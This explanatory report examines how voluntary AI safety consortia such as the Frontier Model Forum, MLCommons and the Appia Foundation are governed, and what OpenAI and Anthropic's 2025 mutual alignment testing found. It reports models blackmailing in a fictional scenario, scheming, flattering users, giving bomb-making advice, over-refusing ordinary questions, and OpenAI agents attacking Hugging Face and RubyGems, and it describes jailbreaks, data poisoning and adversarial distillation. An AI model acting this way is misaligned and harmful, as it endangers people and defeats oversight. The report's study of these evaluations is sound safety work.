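# How voluntary AI safety consortia are governed, and whether their lead organisation needs a formal mandate

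## What is a voluntary safety consortium, and what does it mean to lead one?

A voluntary safety consortium is a group of separate AI developers that agree to share safety work and may leave when they choose. Its members are typically frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. A prominent example is the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry-supported non-profit founded in 2023. Another may follow. In September 2026, The Information reported in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* that the three companies hoped to launch a standards body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), by the end of the year or early in 2027.

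Research on how organisations work together treats voluntary consortia as networks. *Modes of Network Governance* (Provan and Kenis, 2008) defines a network as three or more legally autonomous organisations that pursue a collective goal alongside their own, which excludes a deal between two companies. Members have little formal accountability to the group and follow its rules voluntarily. With three or more members, someone has to arrange meetings, look after confidential material and notice when a member stops contributing.

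### What developers can share

The most direct form of sharing involves evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Developers can exchange the test methods, the results, or both. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic went further, and each ran its own internal evaluations on the other's models. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that this exercise was limited to publicly released models. Access to a rival's unreleased models would let testers find faults before customers do, but it would also reveal much more about what the rival is building.

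Developers can also warn each other about software vulnerabilities, safety incidents, near misses, or new tricks for getting a model to ignore its safeguards. In 2023, companies promised the White House that they would "work toward" sharing information on dangerous capabilities and on attempts to circumvent safeguards. To assess that promise, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) counts information as shared with other companies only if it goes beyond what the developer has already told the public.

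Developers can also share resources by building common software for running evaluations, lending computing power for safety tests, or paying jointly for outside research, as FMF members do through a fund for independent researchers. Felstead's list of possible collaborations also includes common technical standards and an agreement to pause development when a model crosses a danger threshold. These last two are more demanding for members than the rest. A company can send a threat report without changing its plans, whereas a pause may force it to give up a product launch.

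### Why rivals share, and why they hold back

Rival AI companies benefit from sharing safety work because they face many of the same attackers, and a trick that defeats one company's safeguards may well work on another's. Sharing also saves each company from repeating work a competitor has finished. And a serious accident at one company can hurt them all, because governments may respond with burdensome rules for the whole industry.

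Developers also lose little by sharing some safety knowledge. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a statement from a conference of AI scientists, compares AI developers with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for aircraft orders but collaborate on safety information and standards. It suggests that AI developers could do the same in areas such as risk evaluations, risk-management standards and certain ways of verifying claims about a system.

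Evidence from self-driving cars is less encouraging. Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *My Precious Crash Data*, interviewed twelve employees of autonomous-vehicle companies who work with records of crashes and near-crashes. The interviewees regarded safety knowledge as proprietary and as a competitive advantage. The records are expensive to assemble and reveal how a company's models and infrastructure work, so sharing them is contentious even between teams in the same company. Tools for sharing already exist, but the researchers think the companies lack a reason to use them. Twelve interviews in another industry cannot establish how AI developers behave, but the trade-secret problem readily applies to them too.

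The two accounts are compatible if they concern different material. A description of a dangerous road junction reveals little compared with a recording of how one company's car handled it. Sandhaus and colleagues therefore suggest shared virtual platforms that contain crash-prone road scenarios but keep each company's own models hidden. The AI equivalent would be to share a test but keep the detailed results private. Research is harder to separate in this way, because work that makes an AI system safer often also makes it more reliable, and therefore a better product. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) raises this difficulty in a discussion of AI safety institutes (AISIs), the government bodies that test advanced models.

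Companies also have legal reasons to stay silent. Competition law restricts what rivals may agree on, and Felstead argues that the possibility of an antitrust case can deter safety work even where the fear is unfounded. An incident report can also become evidence against the company that wrote it. When the Australian government announced plans for mandatory incident reporting in November 2026, the law firm Piper Alderman noted in *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) that the announcement included no limit on how officials might later use the reported information.

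A developer may also fear looking worse than a competitor. Customers can rarely judge how safe an AI system is, so a published count of incidents would be one of the few figures they could compare. The company that searches hardest for problems might then report the most and appear the most dangerous.

The remaining obstacle is free-riding, which here means benefiting from other members' safety work without contributing a fair share. It is part of a wider problem that Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) analysed in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* while they worked at OpenAI. Suppose two developers are close to releasing similar systems. One shortens its safety testing to come out first, so the other shortens its own to catch up. They end in roughly the order they began, each with a riskier product than it wanted. Economists call this a collective action problem: everyone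 would do better if all cooperated, yet each expects to gain by defecting. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors.

Askell and colleagues acknowledge that their argument assumes being first brings at least a moderate advantage. Late entrants sometimes do better because they can learn from the leader's mistakes. Another objection is that drug companies also gain from speed, yet they do not sacrifice the safety of medicines to compete. Askell and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that regulation, self-regulation, liability and market pressure make established industries bear more of the cost of their own failures.

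They name five conditions that make cooperation more likely:

- developers trust one another;
- all of them gain a good deal if all cooperate;
- a developer that cooperates alone loses little;
- a developer that defects alone gains little;
- all of them lose heavily if all defect.

Of the conditions, only trust concerns what the companies believe about each other. The others concern what each company stands to gain or lose, which goodwill alone does not change.

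### Three ways to run a consortium

Provan and Kenis describe three forms of governance for networks. In a participant-governed network, the members run the group together, through regular meetings or looser contact. They share power over decisions roughly equally, and no separate organisation acts for the whole. The preparations for SAFA seem to fit this form so far, judging from The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), which describes three companies planning an institution together.

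A lead organisation is a member that coordinates the group while also taking part in its work. Major decisions pass through it, and it has more power than the other members. It may pay the running costs itself or collect contributions. Provan and Kenis found this arrangement in manufacturing, where a large buyer organises its smaller suppliers, and in community health, where a hospital may coordinate other services. In a hypothetical AI example, a developer maintains the shared tests, schedules them, and enters its own models alongside those of its rivals. The problem is that it would be handling its competitors' results.

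In the remaining form, a separate organisation exists only to run the group. Researchers call it a network administrative organisation. It can be one person or a full office with a director, staff and a board. It may be a non-profit even when the members are commercial firms, as Provan and Kenis report of two networks in the wood-processing industry. The Frontier Model Forum fits this description. An executive director runs it, so no member company coordinates its rivals, but the members collectively oversee it through a board of their representatives and fund it through fees.

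Provan and Kenis count the lead organisation as a centralised kind of participant governance, because the leader is itself a member. It is clearer to reserve "participant-governed" for groups with no separate leader. "Hub" can then cover both a lead organisation and an administrative body when the difference does not matter. People also use "lead organisation" loosely for any hub, as in the question of whether a consortium's lead organisation needs a formal mandate. The best form depends on factors such as the number of members and how far they trust each other.

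### Having a hub and having authority

An organisation can be at the centre of a group without being in charge of it. It is the group's hub if it coordinates the other members, but it has authority over them only if they are obliged to follow its decisions.

A hub without the power to command may still have informal authority, meaning influence that others accept because of its expertise, resources, reputation or position. Provan and Kenis observe that a leader often emerges because clients and key resources already flow through it. Members listen to it because they need what it has, but they can ignore it. A formal mandate is a written grant of authority to decide, inspect or penalise. It can come from a contract among the members, government recognition or a statute. Provan and Kenis use "mandate" mainly in a different sense, for how a network or its hub comes into being. For example, an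 outside funder can require a group to have a coordinator without giving that coordinator power to punish anyone.

A group of developers can also take on binding duties without a lead organisation. Felstead discusses one such proposal, by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers would sign a contract with each other. Each would hire a third party to test its models for dangerous capabilities, notify the other signatories when a model failed, and pause certain work until the model met agreed safety thresholds.

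An official title does not guarantee authority either. AI safety institutes are government bodies, but companies can withhold information from them where no law requires disclosure. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* adds that an institute may not know what to request. Within the terms of a strong contract, a private body could therefore have more power over a developer than a public institute that relies on goodwill.

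### The scale of mandate

Formal authority comes in degrees, and the easiest way to judge how much a hub has is to ask what happens when a member refuses to comply.

| Mandate | Who grants it | What the hub may do | What happens to a member that refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody | Convene, advise, and collect what members offer | No formal penalty, though the member may lose goodwill or face public criticism |
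| Members' contract | The members, by signing | Use the powers in the contract, such as running tests or demanding reports | The contract's penalties apply, which may include expulsion or a claim for breach |
| Government recognition | A government agency | Write and apply rules that the agency accepts, often under its supervision | The hub may discipline the member, and the agency may step in or withdraw benefits tied to compliance |
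| Statutory power | A legislature | Inspect, demand information or impose penalties within the limits of the law | Legal penalties follow, and leaving the consortium does not end the duty |

Alaga and Schuett's work on pausing shows how one task changes along this scale. In the loosest version, a developer whose model fails a test decides for itself whether to stop, with only public pressure to push it. In a contractual version, every developer signs an agreement with the same auditor, which tests all their frontier models. If one company's model fails, the others must also pause certain work. In the strictest version, the law requires the pause.

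A contract binds only those who sign it. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected calls for industry-wide coordination on safety standards, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). The company holds that each developer should answer for the safety of its own products. An agreement between Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, however strict, would give their hub no power over Meta.

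Government recognition is the least precise step, because it can mean anything from a few approving words from a minister to an agency reviewing a body's rules and backing its decisions. A stronger form is the self-regulatory organisation, a private body that makes and enforces rules for its industry, often under an agency's supervision. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a US-backed standards body for AI that might take this form, and compared it with FINRA, which oversees American brokers and investment firms.

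The plan for SAFA follows the same model. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies first wanted federal oversight and then turned to a body of their own. The Information describes that body as having no government oversight. If so, SAFA could be designed like a financial self-regulator but have only the authority its members agree to give it.

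Australia's proposal is at the top of the scale. The government plans to require frontier AI companies to allow independent evaluation of their models and to report incidents rapidly, and a new public regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties". The plan has no start date yet and does not specify which companies or models it would cover. A legislature could in principle give some of the regulator's power to an industry body, but compliance with the duties set by law would still be compulsory. A developer that resigned from every consortium would still have to comply for as long as it operated in Australia.

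Giving a hub more authority can reduce cooperation. If it can punish members, they have a reason to tell it less, unless they also have a duty to report and some protection when they do. Research offers limited guidance on how to balance authority and cooperation. *Modes of network governance revisited*, a review of some fifteen years of studies that build on Provan and Kenis, finds that scholars have widely adopted their vocabulary, but that more theory and testing are needed on when, how and why to use structures of authority. On AI, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds only limited evidence on whether developers' voluntary safety measures work over the long term. When does a consortium of rival developers need a hub, and how much of a mandate does that hub need?

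## How are the existing consortia of AI developers organised?

AI developers already belong to several voluntary consortia with different purposes. The Frontier Model Forum lets six large companies exchange confidential safety information. MLCommons, which has over 125 members and affiliates, builds public tests of AI systems. The Appia Foundation, which began in June 2026, plans to write criteria for checking whether AI systems meet standards and laws. Each has a separate administrative body, and none has said it can stop a member from releasing a dangerous model.

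### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023. In its founding announcement, the Forum invited other frontier developers to take part and promised an advisory board to help guide its priorities (Frontier Model Forum, 2023). The founders announced Chris Meserole as executive director that October. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the dated list in the Forum's *Publications*.

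The membership had not changed two years later, when Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, named the same six companies to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives on 4 June. Later that year the Forum released a method for rating jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Its announcement, *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, quotes executives from every member except Meta, but that is not enough to conclude that Meta has left.

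Several important developers are outside the Forum, including Elon Musk's xAI, the French company Mistral and all the Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek. It is unclear whether any of them applied. A company that wants to join must meet three conditions, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page sets out:

- **Capability.** It must prove that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale.
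- **Safety record.** It must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks and publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing them. It must also support outside research and have a safety review process that can delay or suspend a release.
- **Commitment.** It must take part in the Forum's activities and help pay for them for at least three years.

For membership purposes, the Frontier Model Forum defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all models that have been in wide use for at least a year. A company can therefore qualify even if it is some months behind the leaders. The Forum says it chose a broad definition so that more companies could contribute.

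The safety condition is the most demanding of the three because it requires a company to show that safety reviews can interfere with its product plans. But the company runs those reviews itself. The Forum checks that a review process exists and does not decide when a company must delay a release.

### Who runs and pays for the Forum

The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the American tax category for trade associations and similar business groups. Such groups may lobby, but the Forum has a policy against it. It still gives governments technical advice, and had published five responses to official consultations by July 2026. The difference between advice and lobbying can be small. Meserole told Congress that he would not advocate specific policy measures, then listed priorities that included clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law.

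The board that oversees Meserole has six members, one from each member company, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). Most work in policy or public affairs, including Anthropic's head of global affairs and OpenAI's head of national security policy. Nobody from outside the member companies has a seat. The report does not mention an advisory board, and it does not explain how the board votes or whether one company can block a decision.

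The Forum received operating revenue of $2 million from members' fees in the 2024 fiscal year and $3 million in 2025, which is very little compared with the cost of developing a frontier model. If the six members had paid equal shares, each would have contributed about $500,000 in 2025. The annual report does not break down fees by company, so it is unclear whether the largest members pay more or have more influence as a result.

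### What the Forum produces

The Forum divides its work into four streams, which cover biological risks, cyberattacks, the security of the models themselves, and frontier AI frameworks. These frameworks are documents describing the dangerous capabilities a developer will test for and the safeguards it will use. By the end of July 2026 the Forum had published eighteen issue briefs and five longer technical reports.

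In the biology stream, for example, the Forum brought together biosafety experts from inside and outside the companies every two months. Their discussions informed a brief on when a model's biological capabilities call for further assessment or stronger safeguards. Another brief sorted test results into those to make public, those to share only with trusted experts, and those to keep private. These documents record where the companies agree, but a member that ignores one faces no announced penalty.

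The jailbreak framework is more practical. Assessors score a jailbreak on how much capability it unlocks, how wide a range of capabilities it covers, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. Two companies that receive the same report could then agree on how urgent it is. The first version is preliminary, and the Forum still needs to test whether different assessors reach similar ratings. The Forum invited public comments until 21 December 2026 and said it would review them with its members.

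The Forum also manages the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million programme of research grants. The four founding companies set it up in late 2023 with the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The fund awarded $4 million to twelve recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to eleven in its second, in November 2025.

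One grant helped the research group SecureBio build the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about solving practical problems in virus research. Developers can use it to judge whether a model could help someone carry out dangerous laboratory work. Regulators and academic researchers can also obtain the test, so it benefits more than the Forum's members.

However, the Forum, which AI developers oversee, now manages the fund for independent research into their products. The Meridian Institute, a separate organisation, ran the fund until 2025, when Meridian announced that it was closing and the Forum took over. The philanthropic donors may provide some balance, but the annual report does not describe who selects the recipients or how the Forum handles conflicts of interest.

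### The information-sharing agreement

The founders asked the Forum to create a secure way for companies, governments and others to share information about AI risks. The Forum began with small trials, helping to notify researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on malicious users. The trials required little of either company, since both were making the findings public anyway.

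Meanwhile, the members' experts and lawyers spent about a year working out what the companies could share in confidence and what legal protection they needed, including protection against antitrust claims. All the members then signed an agreement, which the Forum made public on 28 March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes three categories of information:

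- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that let someone defeat a model's safeguards or corrupt its behaviour. Examples include jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material in the data that a model learns from.
- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. A member might share who is behind an attack, how it works, or signs that would help others detect it.
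- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to develop biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, or operating without human control.

A member that discovers a new jailbreak can send the details to other members through the Forum's confidential channel, but sharing is voluntary. The 2025 terms restrict the exchange to member companies, so neither government agencies nor non-member developers such as xAI would receive the warning through this channel. The Forum has not specified in its announcements whether every report goes to all six members or whether the sender can choose the recipients.

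Companies that receive a shared jailbreak may use it only for safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted purposes, including improving safeguards, designing evaluations, detecting attackers and preparing for incidents. A recipient could create artificial training examples to teach its own model to resist the jailbreak, but it could not use a rival's warning about a powerful new capability to build a better product.

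The agreement therefore places more obligations on companies that receive information than on those that hold it. A member can keep a discovery to itself, but once it shares the discovery, the others must respect the limits on its use. This partly eases the fear of losing trade secrets. However, a warning that a model has acquired a new ability also reveals to rivals that the ability is possible, and their engineers will still know this when they return to product work.

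### What outsiders can learn about the sharing

The Frontier Model Forum reports that the agreement works. In its *Progress Update* of February 2026, the Forum announced that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. Three months later it reported "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

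Neither account gives the number of reports, the names of the companies that sent them, or an example of a safeguard that a company changed as a result. Some secrecy is necessary, because a published jailbreak could help attackers. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Cyber Workstream* page gives a similar reason for having experts review all its cyber publications before release. But the Forum could publish the number of reports, or the usual delay between a discovery and a warning, without revealing how any attack works. Without such figures, outsiders cannot tell whether all six companies contribute or some are free-riding.

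The most specific public example comes from a press report. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) cites unnamed people who said three members were sharing information about adversarial distillation through the Forum. Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. It is adversarial when someone does it on a large scale and against the terms of service of the stronger model's owner.

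Meserole argues that copying a model is a safety problem because the copy acquires the original's capabilities without its safeguards. It is also a commercial problem, since it lets competitors catch up cheaply. The example shows that rivals will share information when they have a common opponent and something to lose. It is weaker evidence that a company would report an embarrassing fault in its own model.

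The Forum wants to keep this kind of sharing separate from incident reporting, in which a company notifies a government authority of a serious event, usually because the law requires it. It considers voluntary channels better suited to near misses and early warning signs, and worries that companies would share less if joining such a channel triggered a legal duty to report. That concern is reasonable, but the separation also keeps a good deal of information from governments.

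The agreement may eventually extend to more organisations. In February 2026 the Forum planned a trial with other frontier developers. In May it was still working to include them and was exploring ways to share information with governments.

### MLCommons

MLCommons, by contrast, accepts companies, universities, public bodies and individuals as members. Even companies on the US Commerce Department's trade-restriction lists may join, although they can take part only in open projects. MLCommons creates benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI systems, and its AI Risk & Reliability working group develops a family of safety benchmarks called AILuminate. According to MLCommons' *AI Risk & Reliability*, these should guide developers, help customers decide what to buy, and inform policy negotiations.

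Voting rights at MLCommons depend on the type of member as well as on payment. Its *Get Involved* page lists annual dues of $90,000 for a company with at least 500 employees and $18,000 for one with between 10 and 499. A new member also pays a one-time fee equal to its annual dues. The page lists an increase from June 2025, so current charges may be higher. Companies of both sizes can vote, and so can academics, who pay nothing.

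Government bodies and non-profits join as observers, who can take part in the technical work but have no vote on how the consortium runs. The larger ones pay the same dues as companies of similar size. At the Frontier Model Forum, public agencies and academics can become members only if they build frontier models.

Board members and working group chairs are elected. *Congratulations and Welcome to our new WG Chairs and BoD members* (Kanter, 2024) announced the results for the 2024–2026 term, which included a seat reserved for an academic. A frontier developer on this board would share power with people who do not build frontier models.

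The AILuminate group is open to people whose organisations have not joined MLCommons. This makes it easier to collect tests from many sources. But because anyone could join a discussion of, for example, an unpatched vulnerability, the group is unsuitable for the secrets that the Forum handles.

Working group participants sign a contributor licence agreement. Such agreements usually let contributors keep the copyright in their work while allowing the organisation to use and distribute it. The membership page does not set out the terms or specify who owns the finished AILuminate tests and results. Ownership matters because whoever controls a safety benchmark's questions can decide who sees them in advance, and a developer that obtained them early could train its model to pass.

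### The Appia Foundation

The Appia Foundation is the newest of the three. The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts shared software and standards projects, announced it on 17 June. Its thirteen initial members include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Amazon, Anthropic or Meta. Most of the members are businesses that use, supply or assess AI, such as Mastercard, Siemens and the chip designer Arm. Craig Shank is its executive director.

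Appia plans to turn general standards and laws into specifications that an assessor can check. One set will describe what a system must do, and another will explain how to evaluate it. The specifications will come in modules, so that companies can reuse each other's evidence. For example, a bank might build a customer-service assistant on another company's model. If the developer had already shown that the model met the relevant requirements, the bank could rely on that evidence and assess only the parts it had added.

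OpenAI, which helped to found the organisation, wants outside assessors to be able to check conformity with standards. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* calls this "a critical missing trust layer". Some other members have a business interest in such checks. The chief executive of Armilla AI, for instance, expects shared criteria to help insurers price AI risk. These companies could press for specifications strict enough to be useful, though they would also profit from a larger market for assessments.

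It is less clear who will control the specifications. The Appia Foundation is hosted by the Joint Development Foundation, a part of the Linux Foundation that provides a corporate structure for standards projects. The Joint Development Foundation tells organisers that each project has its own charter and governance. Under its terms for one earlier project, steering members could sit on the committee that ran the project, while general members could join only the working groups. The committee also decided whether to admit new members.

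Appia has the same host, so it may follow this pattern, but its charter could differ. The launch announcement does not list any fees or explain how members will make decisions. It promises that the specifications will be publicly available, but that does not determine who will own the copyright or whether members must let others use any patents that a specification depends on.

### What each body can require

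| | Frontier Model Forum | MLCommons | Appia Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Governance form** | Administrative body with an executive director | Administrative body with elected leaders | Project with an executive director, under the Linux Foundation |
| **Who decides** | A board with one representative from each of the six members | An elected board; companies and academics can vote | Not stated at launch; possibly a steering committee, as in other projects with the same host |
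| **Who pays** | Member companies | Companies and larger observers; academics and individuals join free | Not stated at launch |
| **What is shared** | Confidential warnings among members; public guidance and research | Benchmarks, data and test methods | Public specifications for assessing AI |
| **Who can join** | Frontier developers that meet the safety and funding conditions | Organisations of any kind, and individuals | Organisations across the AI industry; detailed conditions not stated at launch |
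| **Penalty for non-compliance** | None listed in the membership conditions or announcements | None listed in the membership conditions | None stated at launch |

All three bodies can set conditions for taking part. The Forum can refuse a company that has no safety review process, and MLCommons can require its contributors to sign a licence. These powers come from membership terms and contracts, so they belong on the second level of the scale of mandate. They mostly concern members' behaviour inside the consortium. Neither the Forum nor MLCommons has announced a rule that would require a member to report a vulnerability, pass a safety test or delay a release.

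The C2PA, a coalition that sets standards for recording the origin of images and other media, has the same legal host as Appia. C2PA members agree to follow its charter and any policies that its steering committee later adopts or changes. If Appia uses similar terms, its committee could add to members' obligations without asking each member to sign another contract. However, agreeing to follow the rules for writing a specification does not in itself oblige members to build products that meet it.

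Developers could still come under pressure to meet the specifications if customers refused to buy systems without evidence that they conform, or if regulators accepted the specifications as proof of compliance with a law. Appia would then influence developers that had never joined it, although the power to penalise them would remain with the customers or regulators.

The Forum describes its role as a "mandate", by which it means the tasks that its founding companies gave it. The same companies provide its income and sit on its board, which would make strict enforcement difficult. If all six paid equal fees, expelling one would cost the Forum a sixth of its fee income and close a channel for warnings about that company's models. MLCommons depends less on any single member but has less access to developers' secrets. Members can also bypass a lead organisation and deal with each other directly,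 as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025 when they tested each other's models.

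## Can developers cooperate without a lead organisation?

Two developers can run a joint safety project without a lead organisation or any other hub. OpenAI and Anthropic did so in the summer of 2025, when each tested the other's models and published its findings. Direct cooperation becomes harder as more companies join, because each has to reach an agreement with every other. Some tasks, such as collecting incident reports anonymously, need an intermediary from the start.

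### How OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

Each of the two companies chose its tests from the alignment evaluations it already used in-house, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. They did not write a common set of tests. Anthropic ran its tests in June and early July 2025, and both companies published their results on 27 August.

Anthropic and OpenAI each tested the other's models through an API, an interface that lets outside programmers send requests to a model, so neither had to hand over its models. Both also relaxed some of the safety filters that operate outside a model, because these would have interfered with the tests, but the models kept whatever caution they had learned in training. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) point out in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* that the results therefore describe the models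 and not products such as ChatGPT, which can add further instructions and filters.

| | Anthropic's tests | OpenAI's tests |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival's models** | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 |
| **Main behaviours** | Helping with misuse, flattering users, whistleblowing, self-preservation, evading oversight | Following the right instructions when they conflict, resisting jailbreaks, inventing facts, scheming |
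| **Examples of scale** | About 1,000 simulated conversations, plus 250 longer ones, to score misuse | 13 scheming scenarios, each run 100 times; 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 versions |

Each company also ran the tests on its own models for comparison. Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic found that no model from either company was severely misaligned, and judged OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well aligned as Anthropic's own models. They were more worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which gave simulated users detailed advice on making bombs and planning terrorist attacks, often in response to a simple request.

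The o3 model was too cautious slightly more often than the others, clearly so in about 4% of conversations, compared with less than 1% for Claude Sonnet 4. In a fictional scenario that gave models a reason to blackmail someone, o3 blackmailed the person in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%. Anthropic had to modify the scenario for these two models, so their scores are not directly comparable with those of the others.

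OpenAI (2025), in turn, found that both Claude models and o3 scored perfectly on a test of whether they would reveal a hidden password. The models differed most clearly on factual questions. The Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of them, which kept their errors low but made them less useful. In one test about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers but also invented more facts. The two companies' models barely differed in scheming, which in these tests meant taking a forbidden action or lying about it.

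Both companies published some results that favoured their competitor. This suggests that rivals can test each other fairly, at least when both plan to publish and each knows the other is testing its models. They also exchanged results before publication to reduce misunderstandings. This gave each a chance to correct errors, but outsiders cannot tell whether it also led them to soften criticism.

### Why the results were hard to compare

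Each company had designed its tests with its own models in mind. OpenAI had developed almost all its scheming scenarios by looking for weaknesses in its smaller reasoning models. A Claude model might pass them and still have weaknesses that nobody had looked for.

Anthropic's software represented tools, such as a command line, in a text format that suited Claude but was less familiar to OpenAI's models. GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with tools in about 6% of all conversations, and Bowman and colleagues thought their own software was almost certainly the reason. The software also could not preserve a model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next, which may have put o3 and o4-mini at a disadvantage. Anthropic left out o3-pro, then OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because it did not work with the API that Anthropic's tools supported best.

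OpenAI used an automatic grader to decide whether a model had resisted a jailbreak, and the grader sometimes marked a tactful refusal as a failure. It made this mistake more often with the Claude models. After checking many answers by hand, OpenAI's researchers concluded that grading errors explained most of the apparent gap between Claude and OpenAI's reasoning models in one of the jailbreak tests.

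Both companies warned readers against using the results as a precise ranking. The exercise was better at finding possible faults than at showing which company's models were safer. It also could not influence the release of the six models it covered, which were already public. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 by the time the reports appeared.

### Have they done it again?

OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have published another round. Bowman and colleagues expected closely coordinated exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing, because they take a lot of organising and require expertise in unfamiliar models. They thought publishing the test materials for others to use would often be easier. OpenAI was keener to continue, but wanted more standardised tools and saw a particular role for independent evaluators, including the American and British government institutes.

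OpenAI and Anthropic did discuss a successor, and The Information made the talks public on 21 September 2026 in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, describes a proposed legally binding agreement that would give each company API access to the other's commercial models and require it not to retain the other's data. The agreement excluded unreleased models, according to AzerNEWS's *OpenAI said to have been nearing AI deal with Anthropic*.

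It is unclear what happened to the plan. Rai wrote as if negotiations were continuing, while 华尔街见闻's Chinese news item *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试* dates the talks between the companies and their lawyers to earlier in 2026. AzerNEWS reports uncertainty over whether the companies finalised the deal before OpenAI's security incidents, in which its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face and the software service RubyGems. Ehsan (2026) claims in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the companies abandoned the plan at the contract stage, but the other accounts do not confirm this.

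Signing a contract would have made the companies' testing more formal, but it would not have given either company earlier access. Independent evaluators can get much deeper access. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the work, evaluators may see source code, training data and checkpoints (saved versions of a model), according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo's access includes some unreleased models. A developer risks less by showing such material to an evaluator than to a company that could use it to build a competing product.

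Government institutes can also work with several rivals at once. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, reported that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to find security weaknesses. Both companies described specific improvements they made as a result. Neither institute runs a consortium of developers, but each can apply what it learns from one company when it tests the next.

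### The case for working directly

Felstead's paper on collaboration between AI developers argues for more direct cooperation. Two willing companies could manage five of the seven forms he lists, from warning each other about incidents to building models together for use in safety tests. They could also attempt the other two, common technical standards and an agreement to pause development, but a standard that only two companies follow does little for the industry, and a pause by only two gives other developers time to overtake them.

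According to Felstead, a body like the Frontier Model Forum is useful for agreeing on broad principles, communicating about policy and sharing some information. Direct relationships between companies can go deeper, because the companies can make binding commitments and their staff can exchange expertise in person. He also expects cooperation to give each company a stake in the other's safety. He regards the two approaches as complementary.

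The 2025 exercise supports part of this argument. Both companies reported learning something about their own models or tests that they might otherwise have missed. But neither announced a commitment to change anything as part of the exercise, and the companies then came close to a binding agreement but did not announce one. Felstead leaves the detailed design of such agreements to later work, so he does not estimate how much time or money they would take.

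The obstacle that concerns him most is uncertainty about antitrust law, for which he proposes several remedies in the United States:

- **Joint research.** Congress could extend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, under which courts weigh the benefits of joint research against any harm to competition. An agreement to pause would need a special exception, since the Act does not protect agreements that restrict output.
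- **Information sharing.** Congress could exempt exchanges about the risks of frontier models, as it did for cybersecurity threats in 2015.
- **Official guidance.** The antitrust agencies could replace the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024, and state which AI safety work is acceptable.
- **Advance review.** Developers could ask the Department of Justice how it would respond to a particular plan, although its answer would not bind it later.

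OpenAI seems less worried about the law. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said in September 2026 that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for an antitrust exemption, according to Digi.no's *OpenAI samarbeider med Anthropic og Google om KI-sikkerhet*. Even if he is right, legal clarity would not make one company's tests suit another's models. The companies would also still have to organise each exercise, and that work made Anthropic doubtful about repeating the first one.

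### How the work grows with each new member

When developers rely on separate agreements with each other, the number of agreements grows quickly as the group grows. Each of *n* developers can make an agreement with *n* − 1 others. Multiplying *n* by *n* − 1 counts every agreement twice, so the total is *n*(*n* − 1)/2. If each developer instead makes one agreement with a hub, the total is only *n*.

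| Developers | Direct agreements between all pairs | Agreements with a hub |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 15 | 6 |
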